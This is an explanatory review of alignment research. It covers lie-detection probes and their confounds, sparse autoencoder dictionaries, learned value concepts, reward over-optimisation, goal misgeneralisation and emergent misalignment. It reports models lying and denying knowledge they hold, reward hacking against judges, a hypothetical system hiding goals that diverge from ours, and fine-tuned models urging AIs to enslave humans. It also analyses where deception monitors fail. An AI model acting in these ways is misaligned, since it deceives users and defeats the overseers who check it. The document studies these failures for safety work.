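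The wording of the prompts matters more than almost anything else in building these probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and dishonest prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the part of the response. The choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of facts for 2.5%.

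Natarajan and colleagues then tested probes on ten deception datasets. The standard pair of prompts gave an average score of 0.689, and the best all-round pair they could find gave 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. For example, on a set of lies told under pressure, a prompt about dishonesty under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. The 0.797 average is optimistic because they chose the pairs after seeing the results. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so honest and deceptive answers in those datasets can be told apart from the activations, though perhaps partly through cues specific to each dataset.

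### Lies told in character

Role-play also makes it harder to define a lie, since a model playing a flat-earther is staying in character when it denies that the Earth is round. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which tests existing probes, counts such an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. The paper uses this definition because a false answer can harm the user whatever the model's reason for giving it.

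Von Klinski and colleagues had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, among them a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Most existing probes did fairly well at telling the characters' false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones, scoring between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama-3.3-70B. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed an ordinary one, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. To rule this out, the researchers placed both true and false answers after the same character prompt.

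They also checked whether the probes were detecting obedience to instructions rather than truth. The model might get the question "What is 7 + 6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets. A truth probe should favour a correct answer in round brackets over a wrong one in square brackets.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
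| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply when asked whether it had lied | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Developers train assistants to be both obedient and honest, so obedience and truth usually go together in training data. The new probe was trained on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, along with questions where the prompt included an instruction to give the wrong answer. On those questions, obeying meant answering falsely, and the instruction also made the false answer more likely.

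This is good evidence that the older probes failed because of their data, since the new probe used the same kind of simple linear method on the same model. The perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising because the researchers designed the training data to produce it. The 0.976 on the character test is more impressive, but a true answer after a character prompt also disobeys the prompt, so the two tests partly measure the same thing. The new probe scored at least 0.900 with the characters on all three models.

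There are probably other confusions of this kind. On Gemma 4, the probe based on asking the model whether it had lied passed the obedience test almost perfectly, as well as two similar tests for how likely an answer is and what the character believes. But it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that at least one misleading correlation remains to be found, and think others might make their own probe fail.

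### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

Whether "I do not know the answer" is a lie depends on what the speaker knows. One benchmark includes cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. These lies have been especially hard to detect.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, suggested a way to build detectors without labelled lies. They asked a model to play deceptive roles, such as a cover-up operator, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each role and used the differences between roles to choose the directions a probe could read. Probes confined to those directions transferred better between datasets on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They reason that probes often fail on new data because the probes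 have learned accidental features of their training data, even when the model represents the behaviour itself.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested the idea on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and added roles that deny knowledge they have. The direction from these roles flagged 88% of the lies about knowledge. But it also flagged 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims of knowledge, so it was mostly detecting the words of a denial.

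They then compared only replies that consisted of exactly the same sentence, 78 of them lies and 112 honest. The three main role-based directions scored between 0.71 and 0.73. The best 2.5% of 1,000 random directions scored above 0.733 on the same replies, so the role-based directions' scores could be due to chance.

Another approach did a little better. Al Zami and colleagues took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details of real places. They wrote the same denial after every question, then subtracted the model's average activations for the unanswerable questions from its average activations for the answerable ones. The result was a direction for knowing an answer while denying it.

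| Model | Score on identically worded replies | Score that 2.5% of random directions exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The lies and the honest denials were answers to different questions, so some of the success may come from differences in topic. The failure on Gemma is hard to interpret because there were only 34 lies to test, and Gemma may represent its own knowledge differently, represent it at another depth, or not represent it in a usable way.

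### What a dictionary misses on unfamiliar text

Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but what they learn still depends on the text their builders run through the model. In 2024 Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues studied the direction in a small chat model's activations associated with refusing requests. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text represented that direction poorly, and ones trained on chat conversations did better. Both kinds were trained on the same model, so the difference came from their training data.

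Dorrell's 2026 conditions for an optimal dictionary help explain what goes wrong. One condition is that no entry should be active only when a certain other entry is active. Suppose a dictionary has separate entries for "dog" and "labrador". Every labrador is a dog, so both entries would have to be active for a labrador, which the method penalises. Building the dog direction into the "labrador" entry and leaving the "dog" entry off for labradors reduces the penalty. Researchers have seen this happen with an entry for words beginning with S that is not active on the word "short".

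This could easily mislead an overseer. A dictionary entry that activates on many deceptive passages might be labeled "deception" yet fail to activate on a common kind of deception that has its own entry. That failure would come from how the dictionary divides up the cases, and the model might still represent that kind of deception well.

Dorrell checked a dictionary built from web text for the small language model GPT-2. Among 3,700 reasonably active entries, no pair broke the condition on the original text or on English Wikipedia, but some pairs broke it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. An entry for French words borrowed into English was active across much of the French text, including everywhere a certain grammatical entry was active. An entry for islands and beaches became active inside nested indentations in code, where its label was wrong even though it was accurate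 for the text used to build the dictionary.

Counting such violations is an easy way for developers to check whether a dictionary still suits the text they are applying it to, and it needs no labels. A dictionary can pass this check and still be bad, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that two sparse autoencoders can describe the same activation with different dictionary entries, even when both are trained on the same data and model (cited in Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). People who use those entries to explain what a model is doing may therefore get a different explanation from each autoencoder.

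Nelson and colleagues measured the size of the effect in a small language model. Each dictionary had 4,096 entries, of which 40 could be active at once. The researchers trained the standard design repeatedly from different random seeds, matched the most similar entries across runs, and compared which ones were active for each input. The overlap they found means that two runs share, on average, about 23 of their 40 active entries. Allowing entries to count negatively as well as positively raised this to about 31.

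On artificial data, two runs of the paper's most elaborate design chose nearly identical entries. On the language model, the design reconstructed the activations more accurately than any other, but its runs shared only about 22 of 40 entries. So accurate reconstruction, which developers usually aim for, doesn't indicate that another run would find the same concepts.

They also prove that two runs will give nearly the same dictionary and the same active entries if the reconstruction is accurate, entries that appear together point in sufficiently different directions, and the entries occur in varied enough combinations. In particular, no two entries may always be active together.

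The guarantee covers only the distribution of data that both dictionaries learned from. Two runs could also agree on an entry that corresponds to nothing the model uses, so stability doesn't establish accuracy. Nelson and colleagues present stability as a minimum requirement, because if two runs find different mechanisms, at least one must be wrong about how the model works.

### Using dictionaries to look for unknown concepts

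These weaknesses matter less when people use a dictionary to suggest ideas they can check in other ways. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts a researcher couldn't have named beforehand than for acting on concepts already chosen.

Their argument draws on two large evaluations from 2025. The first covered 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier that used the dictionary's entries did no better than one that used the model's activations directly. The second covered 500 concepts, and four simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected them better than dictionaries did. Prompting and further training also beat dictionaries at getting a model to write about a chosen concept. As a result, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave research on dictionaries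 a lower priority.

This is roughly what one would expect, because a dictionary's description of an activation leaves out some of what the activation contains. Someone who has labelled examples of a concept will usually do better with the activation itself. But labelled examples don't help someone who doesn't know which concept to look for. Dictionaries have helped researchers find out which themes in a headline predict how many people click on it, and what a model represents while it adds two numbers. The concept they find may be a familiar one, such as surprise, that they hadn't thought to test.

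Peng and colleagues note that dictionaries are also getting better at handling known concepts, so the division may not last. For now, it suggests combining the tools. An overseer could search a dictionary for features that correlate with the label in a deception dataset, such as obedience or the wording of a denial, and then collect examples that separate those features from deception. A probe fitted to the new examples would do the monitoring. The search would still miss anything absent from the text used to build the dictionary.

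### What an alarm or a silence tells an overseer

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most lies in use, because AUROC measures how well the probe ranks lies above honest answers, while a monitor flags only answers that score above a set threshold. Al Zami and colleagues trained one probe that had an AUROC of 0.936 when separating lies about knowledge from honest answers to similar questions. When they set the threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, the probe caught none of the 139 lies.

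Setting a separate threshold for each dataset changed balanced accuracy, which gives lies and honest answers equal weight, by a few hundredths at most. With the threshold set to flag 1% of a dataset's honest answers, the best of six detectors caught an average of 47% of the lies. If a model gave 100,000 answers, 100 of them lies, a detector with those rates would catch 47 lies and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly one flagged answer in 22 would be a lie. That is good enough for choosing which answers to examine more closely, but far too weak to establish that a particular answer was deceptive.

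An overseer learns less when a lie detector doesn't flag a statement than when it does. The lack of a flag is evidence against the kinds of lie that the detector has caught in realistic tests, at the threshold in use and on the current version of the model, but it is very weak evidence against other kinds. Likewise, a score below chance doesn't show that a model has hidden or lost a concept, unless someone has also tried probes fitted to data in which the concept and its usual correlates don't always occur together.

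Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, so a developer who wants to claim that a model acts on a concept has to test that separately. When Jayabahu added the direction from the successful truth probe to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful at the strengths tested. Ying and colleagues found that pushing a model along domain-specific directions slightly improved its preference for correct answers, while pushing it along the general truth direction slightly reduced that preference. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared two ways of finding a direction. For deception, one was better for detecting the behaviour and the other for changing it, but for sycophancy it was the other way round.

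Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them most and to build a probe for each. A developer who does this can reasonably say that a probe with a known rate of false alarms detects, for example, a model abandoning its own answer to agree with a user. None of these experiments would justify saying that the probe detects deception in general.

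## Whether a learned concept of human values can safely guide a powerful system

Value learning requires more of a concept than monitoring does, since a system that acts on its concept of human values may create unfamiliar situations simply because they score well. It is also difficult to specify what the system should learn in the first place.

### What human values refer to

People care about their friends, trees and the happiness of strangers. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that these are latent variables in people's models of the world. For example, nobody observes happiness directly; we infer it from smiles and other signs, and a smile can be fake. People also valued such things long before anyone knew about quantum fields, so their values can't be defined in terms of the world's smallest parts.

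People care about how the world actually is, not only about their impressions of it. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may want that friend to be living happily somewhere, even if they will never find out. So human values depend on the actual state of things that are defined only within a person's model of the world. The pointers problem is to work out what those things correspond to in the world, or in another learner's model.

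Some human concepts correspond to nothing real. A person can sincerely want ghosts to be happy, but a system trying to help would have nothing to act on. Trees are easier, because examining one tree reveals something about others, and even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that pattern. Natural latents are partly an attempt to identify which human concepts are like trees in this respect.

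Wentworth's main example shows how a system could learn the wrong thing from honest answers. An AI shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world has a genocide in an obscure country, but few of the pictures show any sign of it, so people rank that world about as high as a peaceful one. They give low ranks only to worlds where mass graves appear in the news. The AI could conclude that people want genocides to be hidden.

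Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this, because they would have to predict what the actions lead to. Some actions might not fit their concepts at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern person's concepts. Watching what people do also gives incomplete evidence of their values, because their choices depend on what they believe, and no choice reveals how much they care about someone whose life they can't affect.

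A system that adopts the human model of the world also adopts its mistakes, but a better model may contain nothing that matches what people care about. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that even if the system has a matching concept, it must also connect its own goals to that concept, not just keep track of it as one that humans use. Similarly, a historian can understand a medieval knight's idea of honour in detail without acting on it.

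### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth described how ordinary training might produce an aligned system without anyone solving alignment in theory. His argument has two steps, and he gives odds for each.

The first step is training for prediction. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained this way, including neural networks, would end up with a simple representation of human values. Real networks have to summarise, and they often represent trees in a simple way, such as a single unit or direction. Perfect prediction doesn't require such a representation, since a simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict the forest perfectly and contain everything there is to know about trees, but nothing in it would be labelled "tree". Wentworth expects human values to be represented simply too, because "human" is a natural abstraction much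 as "tree" is, and people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns.

In the second step, developers train the system further on data about what people want. These data are always a proxy for human values, because they record what people said, clicked or noticed. A system that predicted them perfectly would have learned how people produce ratings, including their mistakes. Wentworth's hope depends on the data being noisy enough that human values fit them about as well as the real rating process does. The system would then use the simple representation of human values it already has to predict the data, because that is an easy way to score well.

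He put the chance of this at 10–20% if the first step succeeds. Multiplying by 70% gives 7–14%, and his overall estimate was about 10%. He halved that for the long term, because people would then rely on the system to align its successors with no sure way to tell whether it was aligned itself. If it were aligned, he thought this would be close to the best possible outcome. A system with an approximately correct goal could design a successor without magnifying its own errors.

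The second step depends on the data falling within what Wentworth calls a window, which he says may not exist. The data must be good enough to favour human values over unrelated goals, but too poor to reveal how the ratings came about. A simple calculation suggests how quickly the window closes. Suppose people rate answers by how persuasive they are, this conflicts with what they really value in 1% of comparisons, and one rating in three is wrong at random. When the two conflict, the persuasive answer wins two times in three. Each win is one bit of evidence that persuasiveness explains the ratings, and each loss is one bit against, so the average is a third of a bit per conflicting comparison, or 1/300 of a bit per comparison overall.

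After 3,000 comparisons, the evidence amounts to about 10 bits, enough to cancel a thousand-to-one head start for human values. After 300,000, it amounts to about 1,000 bits, enough to overcome any plausible head start. Real networks don't weigh evidence this efficiently. But a model that has read a great deal of human writing probably already has a concept of what persuades people, so human values may have no head start.

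Wentworth later commented on *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that his 70% for the first step was mostly about the things people care about, and he raised it to at least 85%. He is less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction. The distinction matters because two people can share the concept of liberty and still disagree about how much safety to give up for it.

The first step looks stronger now than it did in 2020, since language models learn from text in which people constantly discuss what they value. The second step looks weaker, because developers train models heavily on feedback. Wentworth expected the main failure to be deception, though not necessarily intentional deception. Developers who try many training methods and keep the systems that seem to do what they want are selecting for systems that look aligned.

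### When the philosopher leaves the room

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, is much more pessimistic than this. In the 2024 essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth tried to find the smallest change to his own beliefs that would lead him to Yudkowsky's conclusions. His best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth would consider a 99% probability of doom reasonable if the hypothesis failed badly, and he gave a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky was basically right to reject it.

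In the extreme case, human concepts have no faithful translation into the system's own, or the translation is too long for the system to hold. Instructions would then fail because their words would refer to something else in the system's concepts. A system that cared about keeping "humans" around might replace people with something that needed fewer resources and met its own definition. Interpretability would give only rough correlations between the system's concepts and ours, and these would break down in new situations. A capable system would realise that its goals would diverge from ours, which would give it a reason to hide them.

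People who replied to the essay wondered how a system could predict humans so well without understanding them. Wentworth offered a toy model, an AI that represents the whole world as quantum fields. Another participant imagined developers training this AI by rewarding it for matching a wise philosopher's judgements. The AI learns to match them perfectly, but it may have done so either by modelling what the philosopher believes or by predicting the vibrations in the region of air where the philosopher was speaking.

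The two rules give the same answers during training. After deployment, the philosopher goes home, but the region of air still exists. The AI's rule still assigns a score to every possible outcome, so the AI can still maximise that score, but the score no longer has anything to do with moral philosophy. Nobody is there to provide a correct answer, so no training signal penalises the mistake.

A participant with a machine-learning background answered that developers hold back data to catch this kind of failure, and that if a product did badly on data produced after its training, the company would lose money and fix it. This is a good reply for failures that people can see, but it is weaker for decisions too complicated for anyone to judge, because the developer has no correct answers to hold back. The same participant thought that someone could always be present to oversee the system, but people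 can hardly review every output of a widely used one.

Others suggested that the system could predict what people would say, such as whether they would call something a company or accept a plan after long deliberation. Wentworth, arguing for a position he doesn't hold, replied that the system would still interpret its goal through its own concepts. If no person will actually deliberate, the prediction has to come from the system's concept of a person deliberating, which might not match ours. He also noted that an AI taking an exam might do better by predicting the grader than by working out what the questions mean.

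Another reply was that a system with concepts so different from ours couldn't read our books or use our science. It would have to rediscover physics by experiment, which would give people time to unplug it. The quantum-field AI escapes this objection because it can simulate readers and authors, but its defenders admitted that this would take an impossible amount of computation. Any real system has to summarise, and Wentworth's argument for natural abstractions starts from that fact. The story of the philosopher is therefore less useful as a prediction than as proof that a system can behave perfectly in training and still have a useless goal.

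One participant gave a reason to expect AIs to represent human values. People behave enough like goal-seekers that treating them as having goals makes them much easier to predict. Knowing what a person would value on reflection helps predict even their confused attempts to describe it, just as knowing the right answer helps predict students' mistakes. But this participant saw little reason for an AI to adopt those values as its own.

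Yudkowsky's reply was milder than the view Wentworth had attributed to him. He wouldn't be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects the match with human concepts to get worse for concepts related to action, and much worse for reflective ones, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. His example of a reflective concept was "easy to understand". An AI may have no general sense of effort, so it might instead sort problems by which of its methods work on them. He considers human values and corrigibility heavily reflective.

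Wentworth responded a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI wouldn't apply a human-like concept of "easy to understand" to itself, but thought it might still need the concept to predict people. He would first use a powerful AI for science and engineering, which he thinks require few reflective concepts. He has also come to suspect that corrigibility isn't reflective.

Yudkowsky guessed that most of the disagreement was instead about whether current training methods can reliably make a system pursue any goal its builders intend, even if the system has the right concept. But Wentworth, like Yudkowsky, doesn't expect current methods to do this. He has more hope for methods such as finding the part of a trained system that searches for plans and giving it a different target. On this point, Yudkowsky and Wentworth are closer to each other than to Pope and Belrose.

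Other replies to the essay disputed what current models show. One reader thought that sparse autoencoders had more or less settled the matter by finding many recognisable concepts in Claude and GPT-4. The GPT-4 study's first author disagreed and called the evidence weak, partly because a dictionary of 16 million entries preserved only the level of performance that GPT-4 would have reached with about a tenth of its training computation.

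Another reader found the natural abstraction hypothesis too vague to be true or false, and preferred to ask directly how likely AIs are to generalise in catastrophic ways. People can run experiments on parts of that question, which is an advantage.

### Why search finds the mistakes

A concept that recognises good plans almost perfectly can still be a bad guide to choosing them. Suppose a system scores possible plans by a learned concept of what people value. For nearly all plans, the score equals the plan's real value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. But one plan in 10,000 scores 11 and has a real value of −100. The system considers some number of random plans and carries out the one with the highest score.

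| Plans considered | Average score of the chosen plan | Average real value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 9.7 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | −0.5 |
| 10,000 | 10.6 | −59.5 |

The concept is right about 99.99% of plans, but a system that considers 10,000 of them will choose a trick about 63% of the time. Its average score rises with each row of the table, so someone watching only the score would see steady improvement.

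Overrating bad plans does more harm than underrating good ones. If the concept had given one good plan in 10,000 a very low score, the system would have passed over a few good plans and done almost as well. Accuracy counts the two kinds of mistake equally, but searching for high-scoring plans favors those that the concept overrates. Kulveit has this worry about a model's concept of "good", based on image classifiers that agree with people until someone looks for exceptions. The decisions that people check could all look fine, and the failures could begin after people let the system make the important ones.

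An imperfect concept does not always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount, which does no harm because it still ranks everything correctly. If the errors are random and follow a bell curve as wide as that of the real values, half of any gain in the score is real, however hard the system searches. The harm depends on how the errors relate to the things that score well. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of real quality, bias and noise, and reward hacking as training that increases the bias instead of the quality.

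Limiting how hard a system searches can help, but it doesn't always protect against tricks. In the table, considering 30 plans captures nearly all the available benefit. Developers limit search in a similar way when they penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Choosing the best of 30 plans corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3.5 bits. But suppose the learned concept gave each trick a score of 1,000 instead of 11. A system that maximised its average score within the same 3.5 bits would use nearly all of that allowance to make tricks more likely, and would choose one about a third of the time. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a general result that limits on KL divergence fail on their own if very large errors are common enough.

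The same paper discusses combining several learned judges as another defence. This reduces reward hacking but doesn't end it, because the judges share systematic errors. If every judge in the example overrated the same tricks, averaging their scores would not correct the error.

### Over-optimisation in practice

Leo Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in 2023, using a fixed model in place of human raters. As they trained harder against a learned copy of that model's preferences, the score from the fixed model itself rose and then fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines with methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

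In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same thing with the lists of criteria that developers now often use to grade open-ended answers. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a cheap language model to check each answer against its list. Every 20 training steps, they also had a stronger model from another company grade answers to a separate set of questions.

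Both judges' scores rose at first. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. The models had learned habits that satisfied general criteria such as "well-organized" regardless of the answer's content, and their answers became repetitive late in training.

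Yang and colleagues' remedy is to leave out a random part of the list at each training step, so that no single habit always earns a reward. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model:

| Criteria left out at each step | Medical, best score | Medical, average over last 200 steps | Science, best score | Science, average over last 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
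| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The remedy slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Even the better of the two science runs lost 16.4 points from its peak. The stronger judge is also an imperfect measure of quality. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias couldn't make one judge's score fall while the other's rose, though a bias that grew as the answers changed could. Without a stronger judge, people would have seen only the rising score, and anyone supervising a system more capable than themselves would probably be in that position.

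More feedback pushes the peak back, but very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the greatest possible improvement from M comparisons grows roughly as √(log M). This is because comparisons reveal which of a limited number of answers is best, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws rises. Doubling the improvement requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. According to the theory, a model should also be allowed to move away from its starting point only in proportion to log M.

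They tested this by training small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The formula accounted for 97–99% of the variation in peak performance when the labels were accurate, and about 95% when a third of them were wrong. For the smallest models, a formula with log M in place of the square root of M did about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

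The theory concerns how much a system can gain rather than how much harm it can do. It treats an answer nobody has compared as average in value. The tricks in the earlier example are far worse than average, as are the outcomes people fear from powerful systems. In those cases, a limit calculated to get the most benefit from the data could still be too loose.

### A coin at the end of the level

Over-optimisation starts with an error in the score, but a system can also learn the wrong goal when every reward is correct. This failure is known as goal misgeneralisation. In the standard example, from 2022, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun. The agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran skilfully past the obstacles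 to the end of the level.

"Get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same rewards, just as "red" and "round" fit the same objects in dataset A. The agent kept all its skill in the new levels, which makes this failure more worrying than ordinary incompetence. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal may do much more harm than one that breaks down in unfamiliar conditions.

Randomizing the coin's position in as few as 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. But someone first had to notice that the coin had always been on the right. That is easy in a computer game, whereas nobody can list everything that has always gone along with human approval.

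Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved in 2025 that a system trained to do well on average can keep the wrong goal if the training levels that distinguish it from the right one are rare enough. Ignoring those levels barely lowers the average score, just as leaving out shape does when red squares are rare. They also considered training for the worst case, which requires the system to keep its largest shortfall from the best possible result small. A system that achieves this can't have the wrong goal in any level that training covers. In their grid-world experiments, methods that search for the levels with the largest shortfalls were more robust than varying the levels at random, though they didn't always find the right behaviour.

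Researchers have also tried to extend a goal to new cases without new rewards. In 2023 Stuart Armstrong and colleagues reported an agent that could pursue the coin in CoinRun's changed levels although it had received no reward information there. In general, the method uses unlabelled examples of the new situation to find several goals that fit the old rewards but differ on the new cases. The system can then act cautiously or ask which goal people meant.

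This is probably the most promising answer to the problem of the red square, because it doesn't require people to think of the red square themselves. But the system must have seen one, even if only without a label, and must include the intended goal among its candidates. A system with no separate concept of a coin could list many goals and still leave out the right one. Asking people also works only when they can judge the new case, which they could not do from the pictures of the quiet genocide.

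### One direction for bad conduct

The best evidence that language models have a broad concept of good and bad conduct is an unintended effect of fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary coding help and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, praised dictators or gave dangerous advice.

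On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned in this sense, while the original model gave almost no such answers. On a broader set they had fixed in advance, about 6% were misaligned. In a control experiment, the assistant in the training conversations wrote the same flawed code, but the users said they needed it for a computer security class. The model trained on these conversations gave almost no misaligned answers. So the flawed code alone didn't cause the change, and what it implied about the assistant's conduct towards the user seems to have mattered.

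Other researchers produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. In some cases, about 40% of the answers were misaligned. They found that a direction taken from one such model's activations could suppress the bad behaviour in a model fine-tuned on different data. OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to look for the cause in its own models and found a feature it called a "toxic persona", which activated strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of good conduct undid most of the misalignment.

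In the 2026 paper *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues asked why a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't learn only to give bad medical advice. They showed that it can, if training also penalises changes in its behaviour on other subjects. But the general solution, behaving badly across subjects, fits the training examples better for the same size of change to the model and is more robust to random disturbances. It also has more effect on how the model predicts ordinary text. This suggests that pretraining had already made "bad conduct in general" an important variable in the model, so fine-tuning only needed to increase it.

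These results support the first step of Wentworth's 2020 argument, because the models learned to associate insecure code with praise for dictators by predicting human text, without being told to. They are also some evidence against the strongest version of the view that Wentworth attributed to Yudkowsky, at least for models trained on human data. Yudkowsky's own version is less affected, since the experiments don't test how a model classifies cases that depend on its own internals.

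The results give much less evidence about where the concept's boundaries lie. Insecure code and harmful medical advice are both clearly bad, so many different concepts would link them. A model might have learned "what harms people", "what a villain would do", "what readers disapprove of" or "what an AI company would penalise". Any of these would make bad behaviour spread from code to conversation, much as four rules fit every object in dataset A. The cartoonish answers about enslaving humanity suggest that fictional villains are a large part of the concept.

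The control with the security class rules out some crude possibilities, such as a concept that covers all flawed code. But the users in that experiment stated their purpose outright, and none of the four concepts would count the assistant's behavior as wrong. The concepts differ on cases such as a whistleblower who breaks the rules to expose a danger, or a polite and popular policy that quietly ruins people's lives.

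A shared direction also doesn't determine the line between good and bad conduct, such as where persuasion becomes manipulation. Researchers could test where a model draws that line by using borderline cases that people have thought about carefully. They would also need to search for the conduct the model rates highest and have people examine it closely, because a system that acted on the concept would do the same search.
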